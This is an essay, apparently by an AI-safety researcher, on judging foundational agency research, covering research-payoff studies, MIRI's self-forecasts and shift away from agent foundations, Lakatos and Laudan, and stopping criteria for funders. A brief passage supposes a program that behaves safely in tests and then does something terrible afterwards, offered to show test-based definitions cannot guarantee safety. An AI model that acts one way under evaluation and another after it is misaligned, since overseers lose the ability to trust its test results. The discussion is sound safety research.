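Six famous cases can't show how typical any of this is, but they do show which signs separate the successes from the failures.

A judge should value a sharp prior question because it makes failure visible, not because it makes success likely. Hilbert and Ackermann gave Turing a sharp question, but Kelvin had one too. He asked whether a knotted vortex can last and give off the right light, and the question was sharp enough for him to tell that the theory was failing. Leibniz had no test for whether a concept was simple, so he could work on his language for most of his life without having to give it up.

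People could usually see the quality of the mathematics long before it had a use, but they couldn't tell from it what the use would be. Competent readers could check Thom's theorem as well as Turing's, and the mathematics lasted in both cases. Only the failure of Zeeman's models of dog aggression and prison riots showed that Thom's theorem didn't fit the systems people most wanted to understand. Good mathematics is some evidence that a theory will be useful for something, but much weaker evidence that it will do what its author promised.

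People with different aims seldom valued the work for the same reasons. Gödel admired Turing's paper because it captured an old concept, while the founders of computer science wanted a theory that would give their subject standing. Hardy loved number theory for its beauty, while cryptographers used it because they needed a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. All of them benefited from the work, but nothing suggests that they would have ranked results in the same order.

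### How far the analogy with agency goes

Turing's case suggests that experts can assess a definition of agency before anyone has a use for it. They would check whether each assumption has a reason that holds up when compared with a familiar case, as Gödel found in Turing's paper. Turing's familiar case was the human computer, and there were thousands of them. Someone defining agency could start from an equally ordinary case, such as a person planning a holiday, and justify each part of the definition by what that person can and can't do.

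But Gödel also thought that nobody who understood the question could choose a different concept from Turing's. Nobody can say that about agency yet, since current definitions conflict even on whether a delivery robot is an agent. A commenter on *Agent foundations* suggests that computation may be a one-off in how neatly mathematicians could formalise it, and that many other intuitive ideas have proved harder to formalise. If so, researchers have to demonstrate that agency resembles computation, and they can't use the resemblance as evidence that they will succeed.

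The precedents are weaker still for research that has to serve one particular purpose. Hardy's subject could go two centuries without any use, but agent foundations is supposed to help make AI safe, and its supporters think it has to do so before somebody builds a dangerous system. If a theory of agents turns out to be useful only in another field, such as biology, it will have failed by their standard, as knot theory did by Kelvin's. Turing settled the decision problem, as he intended, but other people later used his paper for their own aims. Of the three successes, only Shannon's was eventually put to the practical use its author had in mind, and Shannon had the engineering problem in view from the start. His case is therefore a better argument for theory with a definite purpose than for theory whose use nobody can foresee.

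Turing and Shannon both proved limits, and people can use a limit without sharing the plans of the person who proved it. The same may be true of deconfusion research. A programmer who has never heard of Hilbert can use Turing's result to avoid trying to write a perfect detector of endless loops. If someone proved that no agent of a certain kind can both plan far ahead and reliably accept correction, people who design agents from theory would avoid that kind, people who study trained models would check for it, and campaigners for a halt would have a new argument. All three would first need to know whether real systems meet the theorem's assumptions. Helmholtz's theorem about vortices was correct, but it applied to a fluid without friction, and no such fluid filled space.

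## Estimate how often and how soon basic research is used

Famous cases like Turing's paper can't be used to estimate how often foundational work is eventually used, because people mostly retell the cases that turned out to be interesting. A critic described this selection effect in a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*, writing that people hear about elegant mathematics that later became useful but not about work "left in the dustbin of history". The critic expects that most pure mathematics will never have a practical application. The critic also thinks the single story of Einstein's confidence in general relativity before anyone had confirmed it gets too much weight because it is so memorable.

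A commenter, aysja, replied by listing successes that began with abstract thinking, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal". aysja accepted that there is a selection effect, but pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. A low success rate also doesn't measure how much the successes are worth, and aysja credits this kind of thinking with a very large share of scientific progress.

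The critic answered that a forgotten experiment was often useful because it ruled something out. Theorists who can't think of a relevant experiment have no similar way to find out that their theory doesn't fit the problem. This seems right for finished theories. Altair replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, but that after a little over three years he had no theory ready to test and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years.

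### Two rates that are easy to confuse

aysja's claim is about the share of advances that drew on theory, while the critic's is about the share of theory that led to an advance. Both can be right. Suppose scientists complete 1,000 basic research projects, and engineers produce 25 innovations. Twenty of the innovations each draw on a different project, and the other five draw on none.

| Rate | Count | Result |
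|---|---|---|
| Share of innovations that drew on basic research | 20 of 25 | 80% |
| Share of basic research that led to an innovation | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |

If scientists had completed another 5,000 projects that led nowhere, the first rate would still be 80%, but the second would fall to 0.3%. Someone who traces successful innovations back to their origins can measure only the first rate, because the failed projects never enter the sample.

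Even the second rate doesn't show whether the research was worthwhile. If each of the 20 successes is worth 100 units, the 1,000 projects are worth 2 units each on average. Applied projects that succeed half the time, with each success worth 3 units, average only 1.5. So aysja is right that a rare success can justify many failures. But if each of the 20 successes were worth 50 units, the applied projects would be better, and people can seldom predict the value of a discovery to within a factor of two.

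A small field may also never achieve the average result. If 20 projects each have an independent 2% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that all of them fail.

Patents provide some evidence that research has unusually variable results. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more likely to have either very high or very low value. This finding fits aysja's argument, but it covers only ideas that somebody thought worth patenting.

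### Why two American studies disagreed

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense wanted to know which research had improved its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for knowledge in each system that its predecessor had not used, then traced that knowledge back to "events", each a new idea together with the work of examining or testing it. The teams described 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. In 61% of the events, researchers were trying to meet a specific requirement of a system.

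Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research done to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. It traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. About 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of understanding. All five innovations originated in such research.

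One difference is how far back the researchers looked. Hindsight's teams considered only work done after the Second World War, a window of about 20 years, while some of the events in TRACES date from the 1850s. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones, so a 20-year window would have missed most of the non-mission research.

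We can estimate the effect of a 20-year window by taking 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and assuming that the other 30 all followed the timing of mission-oriented research. The window keeps 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30, so the non-mission share falls from 70% to 53%. That is a large drop, but the share is still far above any in Hindsight, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

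Hindsight and TRACES probably reached different results partly because they chose different kinds of technology. Hindsight's teams recorded only what was new in a weapon compared with an older one that did roughly the same job, so they didn't count the physics that made the older weapon possible. The TRACES researchers chose new kinds of technology and stopped at each one's first introduction, before engineers had spent years improving it.

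The definition of an event also affected the results. Project Hindsight itself suggests that a major payoff of undirected research is what engineers learn as students, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which could not be recorded as an event. In TRACES, a different team classified the events for each technology, without detailed common rules, so borderline work could easily have been classified as non-mission research. Simply counting events also gives the transistor no more weight than a slightly better fuse.

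Each sponsor also got results that suited it. The Department of Defense wanted to manage research so that it produced better weapons, while the National Science Foundation was responding to Hindsight and had an interest in defending research done without a mission. The choice of innovations and starting dates could push the results in either direction without anyone falsifying anything. The final Hindsight report does warn against treating it as a case against basic science. It says that someone ignorant of wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor just by looking for a smaller amplifier.

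Between 2004 and 2006, a team at the National Defense University returned to the subject with studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws on those studies. All four systems had gone into full production, so the studies couldn't measure how often research fails either.

### A medical figure that nobody could reproduce

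In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine. They started from ten major advances in treating heart and lung diseases and identified 529 articles they considered essential to those advances. By their count, 41% of the articles were not clinically oriented when the research was done, and 62% reported basic research. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that many people took the 62% figure as justification for funding laboratory work.

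Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid, so they designed another. They chose five of the most important advances in the field by surveying experts, then used publication databases to find and classify the research behind them. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic.

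The two studies cover different branches of medicine and classify research differently, so they don't show that 62% was too high for heart and lung medicine. Grant and colleagues also warn against over-interpreting their figures. But estimates can vary from 2% to 62% between studies, so any single percentage quoted in support of basic research depends mostly on the definitions used to produce it.

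### Following papers forward to patents

Citation databases let researchers start from the research instead of the innovation, which is closer to measuring the second rate. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), using 32 million research articles and 4.8 million US patents. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly, 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent by a chain of citations, and 61% of patents were connected to an earlier paper. The shortest chain was typically two to four citations long, and mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

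The 80% is weak evidence against the critic, because a chain of citations doesn't necessarily show use. Authors cite papers for background, out of politeness, or to disagree with them. If only 30% of citations mark something the later work needed, the chance that all four links in a particular chain do is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Most papers have more than one chain, so the share of papers with at least one such chain would be higher, but it could still be far below 80%. The percentage also leaves out papers that nobody cited.

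But the method misses uses that leave no citation. An engineer who abandons a doomed design because of a theorem she learned at university won't patent that design, so there will be no patent to cite the theorem. Soares expects this kind of benefit from deconfusion.

Citation data are more helpful for comparing papers. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) measured a paper's quality by how often other scientists cited it. High-quality papers were far more likely to appear in patents, and patents that built directly on better science were worth more. Both findings held across disciplines and over time. So scientists' opinion of a paper is some guide to whether anyone will use it, even if they weren't thinking about its use. Part of the effect may be that inventors are more likely to come across famous papers.

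### How long the delay is

| Evidence | Delay before use |
|---|---|
| Hindsight, directed basic research | About 9 years |
| Hindsight, undirected basic research | 20 years or more for some events |
| TRACES, non-mission research | Most often 20 to 30 years |
| Grant and colleagues, research on newborn care | About 17 years |

All of these delays come from research that somebody eventually used. Hindsight's window also excluded delays of much more than 20 years, so its figures probably understate the delays for undirected work. None of the studies covers a period when AI did much of the research, and AI could shorten the delays considerably.

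Some papers go almost unnoticed for decades. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers published over more than a century. Their measure draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year in between, it takes the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, divides it by that number (or by 1 if there were none), and adds up the results. A paper that gains one more citation every year scores 0. A paper with no citations in its first ten years and ten in its eleventh scores

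0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45.

"Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science" (2015) reports no clear boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which are papers that receive little attention for years and then become widely cited. Delays instead fall along a continuous range. One extreme case is a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, which attracted most of its attention from the 1990s onwards. Researchers in other disciplines often discovered the sleeping papers.

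Obscurity is therefore weak evidence that a recent paper is worthless. It also isn't evidence that the paper is a sleeping beauty, because a paper that will attract attention in 40 years looks the same today as one that never will.

If research is useful only before some deadline, a judge needs to combine its chance of being used with the likely delay:

P(used within T years) = P(ever used) × P(delay is at most T years, if used).

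In TRACES, about 15% of non-mission events happened within ten years of the innovation. As an illustration, multiplying that figure by the 2% from the earlier example gives a 0.3% chance of use within ten years. When people defend research on agency by citing discoveries that took half a century to become useful, their examples are also evidence against its being useful soon.

### Why no comparison fits research on agency

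To turn any of this into an estimate for research on agency, a judge has to choose a reference class, a group of similar projects whose success rate is known. Altair compares his field to computability theory, cosmology, and nuclear physics, where researchers got the first detonations mostly right. Another commenter compared it to string theory because both concentrate on extreme conditions that nobody can test, though Altair denies that he is building a theory of idealised superintelligence. Before he changed his mind about realism about rationality, Richard Ngo suggested comparing the field to the study of what makes people happy or start-ups succeed. He argued that in those subjects experimenters can make progress while theorists write ever more elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

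These comparisons give very different estimates. Choosing between them mostly means deciding in advance whether agency has a simple theory, like computation, or lacks one, like happiness.

The quantitative studies don't fit research on agency well either. This research has a definite purpose, like the directed research in Hindsight, but its methods are closer to those of pure mathematics, which is usually many steps from any application. Its supporters also want one particular benefit, safer AI, while the studies count any use by anyone. So Hindsight is not good evidence that research on agency will be useless, nor is TRACES good evidence that it will be useful.

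One finding from Project Hindsight seems relevant. Four bodies of scientific work, including information and filter theory, mattered to an especially large number of weapons. Most of this work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were acutely aware of the problems design engineers faced. Without a comparison group, the study can't support advising theorists of agency to spend more time with people who build AI, though that may be good advice. If the scientists whose work nobody used were just as aware of the engineers' problems, awareness made no difference.

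The same goes for its finding that some important contributions came from scientists whose peers disagreed with their approach and who left to find new funding. The sample did not include scientists who left and turned out to be wrong.

A better study would begin with a complete list of research on agency, such as every paper MIRI published before 2018, and record what became of each one, including forgotten ones. It would have to count both the methods people adopted and the mistakes the research helped them avoid, which would require interviews as well as citation counts. Even then, the sample would be small. If nobody had used any of 50 papers, the true rate of use could still plausibly be as high as 6%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of finding no uses.

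## Set success criteria and stopping rules in advance

A research programme's uses may take decades to appear, so judges need a way to tell whether it is working while it is still under way. Critics of agent foundations think nobody can do this.

### Whether anyone could notice a failure

Suppose a group of researchers makes no predictions, runs no experiments and can call any result progress. They can describe a theorem as a step forward, an irrelevant theorem as a lesson in where not to look, and a failure to prove anything as a sign that the problem was deeper than they thought. They would say much the same whether or not they were on the right track, so we can't use their reports to judge whether they are.

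We can put numbers on this. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of being on the right track, and its members then report progress:

P(on track | report) = 0.3 × P(report | on track) / (0.3 × P(report | on track) + 0.7 × P(report | not on track))

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a group of researchers is on track. If they would report progress whether or not they were on track, a progress report leaves that probability at 30%. But suppose they report reaching a specific milestone, which they had a 60% chance of reaching if they were on track and a 20% chance if they weren't. That report raises the probability to 56%, and missing the milestone would have lowered it to about 18%.

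The anonymous critic of Altair's *Agent foundations* worries about theorists who don't run experiments. For every mathematical model that predicts a complicated system well, the critic expects a million similar-looking models that don't, and theorists can't tell them apart by elegance or proofs. An algorithm may provably run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use, and computer scientists need experience to learn when that matters.

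Nate Showell, the commenter who compared the field to string theory, thinks researchers in both fields use what they can observe, such as known particles or current AI systems, mainly as targets to fit their theories to. Early computer scientists couldn't run experiments either, but they could expect to run them later.

Altair replied that he is trying to build a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked to see some. Cole Wyeth offered one. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from the distribution that Solomonoff induction uses, and apparently they are. Wyeth called the connection with theory "very loose", and the result would be better evidence if people who didn't know the theory had expected the models to fail. But the example shows that ideas of this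 kind can lead to predictions.

### Missing data or missing understanding

Altair mainly answers that he doesn't need more data. Chemists needed it because everyday observations fit many different theories of matter. He thinks intensive discussion with other researchers and decades of living among agents have given him enough information about agency. In *Agent foundations*, he writes that what people know already contains the answers, just as the axioms already determine whether a conjecture is true. He also thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the general theory of computation without inventing the transistor.

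The critic responds that Altair does lack data on how far the systems he cares about behave like agents. People are well described as agents in some ways and badly in others. Mateusz Bagiński, who found Altair's argument clarifying, still thinks agency might resemble a complex system, where theorists can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. Surprising measurements can also show theorists what needs explaining. Biologists knew Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its mass, before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

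Even if Altair has all the data he needs, the comparison with conjectures doesn't fully answer the critic. A mathematician with a false conjecture may find a counterexample, because it is clear what a counterexample would be, but someone with a bad definition of agency may have no similar way to discover the mistake. Theorists therefore need feedback. Proofs and counterexamples can provide some of it, but only if theorists write down beforehand what would count as going wrong.

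### MIRI's forecasts of its own progress

MIRI tried something like this. Early in 2016, according to MIRI (2016), Nate Soares compared the previous year's progress in each research area with what he had expected, and made predictions for the year ahead. From 2017 he made the predictions public. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains the scoring scale, which runs from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"). Each score depends on the largest technical result in the area, so ten modest results earn the same score as one.

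MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* gives these forecasts and scores:

| Research area | 2015 forecast → score | 2016 forecast → score | 2017 forecast → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
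| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the 15 forecasts were exactly right. The 5 for 2016 reflects logical induction, which MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) describes as possibly its most significant technical result to date. The same review reports relatively little progress on error tolerance and value specification, which MIRI had planned to focus on more that year.

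A forecaster should also do better than a simple rule. MIRI's ten forecasts for 2016 and 2017 missed by 10 points in total, while repeating the previous year's score would have missed by only 7. Adding up points is crude because the steps on the scale aren't equal, and ten forecasts are too few to show much. Still, the results give no sign that MIRI could predict its progress better than someone who assumed nothing would change.

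In 2018, Scott Garrabrant took over the forecasts and merged most of the last three areas into one category. The combined forecast for 2016 was off by only 1 point (3 against a score of 4), but the separate forecasts had been off by 3, 2 and 1 points. MIRI pointed this out and published the figures both ways. Anyone who changes their criteria partway through should do the same.

The forecasts had bigger weaknesses. MIRI's own researchers did the scoring, and they scored how important a result seemed rather than whether it made anyone less confused. (After commissioning outside reviews, Open Philanthropy thought progress on the agenda had been relatively limited.) MIRI also named no score that would lead it to drop an area.

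### Private results and a verdict of failure

The forecasts also left out the work that MIRI's leaders came to care about most. In 2017 MIRI began exploratory research that it kept private, partly to avoid helping others build powerful AI sooner. Its forecasts that year covered only public-facing work, and those for 2018 excluded anything it didn't expect to publish soon.

In 2018, Nate Soares announced that most of MIRI's new results would stay private by default. Researchers had said they thought more freely on closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider whether each idea might be dangerous to share. He acknowledged that MIRI would get less feedback from outside scientists and that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

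Outsiders already saw deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, and now they couldn't read many of those arguments. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues had models of which short-term feats indicate progress, but he didn't list the feats. He also apologised because his academic papers did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about. He noted that this is hard to explain partly because the answer to a confusion usually sounds obvious once somebody states it. That is a good reason to write the confusion down before trying to resolve it.

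Soares was optimistic at the time. He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon, and that while working on it he had stumbled on a solution to an older problem. But in December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted him as saying the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive.

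This verdict applied only to a private attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The same update praised some of MIRI's public work on agents, including infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

Soares wasn't sure whether the project had failed because the team carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. If the team made mistakes, another team might succeed, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should try again. Because the work was private, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

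MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and turned to raising awareness and governance research in 2023, according to MIRI (2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* attributes its decision to make public communication and policy its top priority to its leaders becoming more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. Abram Demski, who lost his job, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that engaging with the decision process took up much of his research time that year.

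Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly at MIRI, have since joined a new team at Resolution. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it will continue in the spirit of the old one, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying it. So those who stopped and those who carried on agree about much of the timing problem. MIRI's decision to stop is evidence that its leaders thought time was short, but only weak evidence that the ideas were bad.

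### Progress without experiments

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether a research programme's ideas are getting better. He described a programme as a "hard core" of claims its members won't give up, surrounded by assumptions they adjust. The programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is *degenerating* if they only explain away problems after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this as a radical revision of Karl Popper's distinction between science and non-science.

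In agent foundations, the hard core might be that a general theory of agency exists and matters for safety, and the adjustable part would include particular definitions of an agent. Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations* suggests how to judge the adjustments without experiments. It discusses a formula for solids with flat faces,

corners − edges + faces = 2.

For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician could protect the formula by announcing that hollow cubes aren't proper solids, which would explain nothing. It is better to find the step of the proof that fails. A standard proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. Restricting the theorem to solids that allow this step also excludes a shape like a picture frame, for which the formula gives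 0. An adjustment prompted by one problem has dealt with another. (Other counterexamples require further restrictions.)

Definitions of agency can go through the same process. If a definition counts a rock as an agent because its behaviour maximises some utility function, a theorist could simply exclude rocks, or could notice that someone chose the function after seeing the behaviour and require a function that also predicts what the system will do in new situations. The second fix would exclude many other false agents too. By this standard, Soares's accidental solution to an older problem was a good sign, but he gave up on the project two years later, so a programme can be progressive and still be too slow.

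Larry Laudan judged theories by how well they solve problems. As *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* summarises his view, a theory gets plus marks for solving empirical problems and minus marks for creating conceptual problems or anomalies (observations that don't fit it). More important problems count for more, and a theory progresses when its total increases. A theory that explains no observations can't get plus marks, but researchers can still make progress by removing its minus marks.

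Suppose the standard theory of rational choice has five equally serious conceptual problems, including the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills, and each counts as −1. A new theory that solves three of them and creates one equally serious problem improves the score from −5 to −3. Ten elegant theorems that solve none of them leave the score at −5.

Counting problems can mislead, however. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model*, chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids to Antoine Lavoisier's, even though Liebig's had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had one. Lavoisier thought that oxygen made things acidic, so his theory couldn't explain why compounds without oxygen, such as hydrogen chloride, are acids. One bad problem can evidently outweigh three others, so a judge should ask for the list of problems as well as the total. *Conceptual dimensions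 of theory appraisal* (1988) also criticises Laudan and gives empirical research a crucial role in resolving conceptual problems. If that is right, experiments may help even when the only problem is confusion.

A looser standard is whether research leads to better research. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* reports that John Wentworth, when asked, guessed that about three paradigms separated his work from the right one for alignment. If each step had a 50% chance of leading to the next, the chance of completing all three would be 12.5%. This standard also lets researchers put off any test for a very long time, unless they say what the next paradigm should be able to do and when they expect it.

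### Why neither account says when to stop

Paul Feyerabend called Lakatos's method "anarchism in disguise". As PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* explains, he objected that the method never requires scientists to abandon a degenerating programme. Such a programme might recover, so any time limit, such as five years rather than six, looks arbitrary.

The objection also applies to Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to pursue whichever research tradition is progressing fastest. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticises this suggestion, with particular attention to cognitive science. The fastest tradition may also be too slow. In 2020, MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about other people's alignment research as about their own, so a rule that only compared rivals couldn't have given them a reason to stop.

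Feyerabend's objection is a good argument against a universal rule, but a funder doesn't need such a rule. It can agree with researchers to stop funding them after two years if they miss certain targets, without either side believing there is anything special about two years. The researchers can still carry on with someone else's support.

### A principled refutation

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a 2026 forum post, criticizes people who fail at the field and move on without showing that the task was impossible or very unlikely to succeed. The post takes as its model Immanuel Kant, who by its account argued that there are exactly three concepts of God, which depend to different degrees on facts about our universe, and that none has enough content to support a proof that God exists. To refute agent foundations in the same way, someone would list the levels of abstraction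 at which agency could be defined and the possible definitions at each level, then show that none has enough content for the proof researchers want.

The post uses computation to illustrate levels of abstraction. People can study what a Turing machine can compute at all, how difficult different computations are, which ones are feasible in our universe, or what an actual chip does. The most abstract level is enough to prove that Turing's and Church's definitions agree, but not to work out running times. The author suggests finding the level of an AI alignment proposal by asking how different from ours a universe could be before the proposal stopped working.

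The post doesn't contain such a refutation, but a short argument shows what one might look like. Take all the definitions that depend only on some feature f(x) of a system x, and let S(x) mean that x is safe. Suppose every safe system has an unsafe twin with the same feature:

for every x with S(x), there is a y with f(y) = f(x) and not S(y).

Then no definition at this level can guarantee safety unless it covers no systems, because any definition that covers a safe system also covers its unsafe twin.

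For example, suppose a definition of "aligned" depends only on how a program behaves in a fixed set of tests. For any safe program, somebody could write another that behaves identically in those tests and does something terrible afterwards, so no such definition can guarantee safety. This result is useful because theorists then know to look at something else, such as the program's internal workings. The post's author hopes for results like this, and would welcome either a refutation or a new direction.

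The proposal's author describes the post as incoherent because it is in the middle of a major revision, and says its list of concepts is unfinished. Without a complete list, a refutation would cover only the definitions people had thought of. Proving that no definition can guarantee safety would seriously weaken the case for precise specification, but it would do less damage to the claim that concepts help people avoid mistakes, since a concept can do that without guaranteeing anything. Unsafe twins may also be very rare among the systems people train.

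### Criteria for a two-year project

Suppose two researchers want to know when a system that succeeds at many goals can also adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The delivery robot that can reach any address, but couldn't cope with reversed steering, shows that these abilities can come apart. The researchers and their funder could agree on the following criteria before the project starts:

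| Criterion | What the team writes down at the start | Success by month 24 | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named confusion | Ten published safety arguments that seem to assume, without saying so, that one ability comes with the other | Outside readers can use the new concepts to say what each argument still needs | By month 3, outside readers find the assumption in fewer than six |
| Theorem or counterexample | Five conditions under which success at many goals might guarantee adaptation, such as training in varied environments | A proof for a condition that real systems could meet, or counterexamples to all five | By month 12, no proof or counterexample for any of them |
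| Prediction | A plan to predict which of 20 small trained agents will adapt when their controls are reversed | At least 15 correct predictions, and more than a competent outsider who doesn't know the theory | By month 18, a trial run shows no advantage over the outsider |
| Outside users | Two people with different plans for making AI safe, and what each would do with the result | At least one has changed a design, a test or an argument because of it | By month 18, both have read a draft and found no use for it |
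| Conceptual problems | The current definition and its known problems | Fewer or less serious problems than at the start | Three revisions in a row that only exclude an awkward case |

Either a proof or a counterexample counts as success, so the team has no reason to hide a counterexample. Finding neither doesn't count, however much the researchers feel they have learned. If the project ends at month 3 because the confusion turns out to be rare, the funder saves most of the money.

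For each target, the funder should ask how likely the team would be to hit it even if the research were on the wrong track. Good mathematicians can usually prove something, so proving "a theorem" is a poor target. Gillen's team hopes to use AI to speed up its research, and if that works, the number of theorems will become an even worse measure. Predictions are harder to get right by accident. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 20 agents would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The outsider is included because a coin may be too easy to beat. If nearly all the agents fail to adapt, anyone who always predicts failure will do well.

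The funder should also decide in advance how low the chance of success must fall before it ends the project. In the earlier example, a missed milestone still left an 18% chance that the programme was on track, which may be enough to continue if success would be very valuable. This threshold is easier to set honestly before anyone knows whether the team will miss the milestone.

The team may have good reasons to revise its criteria, but it should keep the original version and report its results under both. If it can't publish its results, it can give dated copies of the criteria and results to someone outside the team who is allowed to say whether the results meet the criteria.

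If the project stops early, the researchers should write down what they tried and which of Soares's three explanations they think is most likely: their own mistakes, the difficulty of the problem, or a flaw in the theory. If they stopped only because powerful AI seemed too close, they should say so, because someone who expects more time may want to continue.

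## Check how far expert judges can be trusted

Even when criteria are agreed in advance, people have to apply them, and experts often disagree about the same work. The best-documented case in research on agency is from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and commissioned reviews of five results that MIRI thought particularly noteworthy.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It also used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

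The two groups answered different questions. The outside reviewers assessed the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and how much the results improved understanding of reasoners who can't work out everything their beliefs imply. They didn't have to say whether that understanding would reduce the risks from AI. The advisers had to judge this, and also how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of it. This was sensible, since a person can judge progress on a plan without agreeing with it.

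Both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper about software that checks proofs about proof-checking software. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, though some thought versions of it could be valuable.

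All four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggests that he may have understood the problem more deeply. But people also spend longer on topics they already find promising, so his optimism is hard to interpret.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much the verdicts varied. One paper, "Asymptotic Convergence", is about predicting when the correct answers may arrive after unlimited delays. The table lists two disagreements about this paper and one about the paper on proof-checking.

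| Subject | One reviewer | Another reviewer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of "Asymptotic Convergence" | Some earlier results already allowed unlimited delays | No other paper seemed to have considered them | Reading the earlier papers |
| Difficulty of "Asymptotic Convergence" | A couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write it up correctly | A day or two for a competent graduate student | Giving the problem to people who haven't seen the solution |
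| Promise of the proof-checking paper for AI safety | About the same as other proposed research | Less than usual | Partly, finding out how future AI systems reason |

Averaging these answers would be useless. If one reviewer knows of an earlier result and the other doesn't, the average would wrongly rate the paper as half new.

### What Soares accepted and what he disputed

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that a second paper, "Inductive Coherence", needed natural examples, and agreed with nearly all of one of the harshest reviews.

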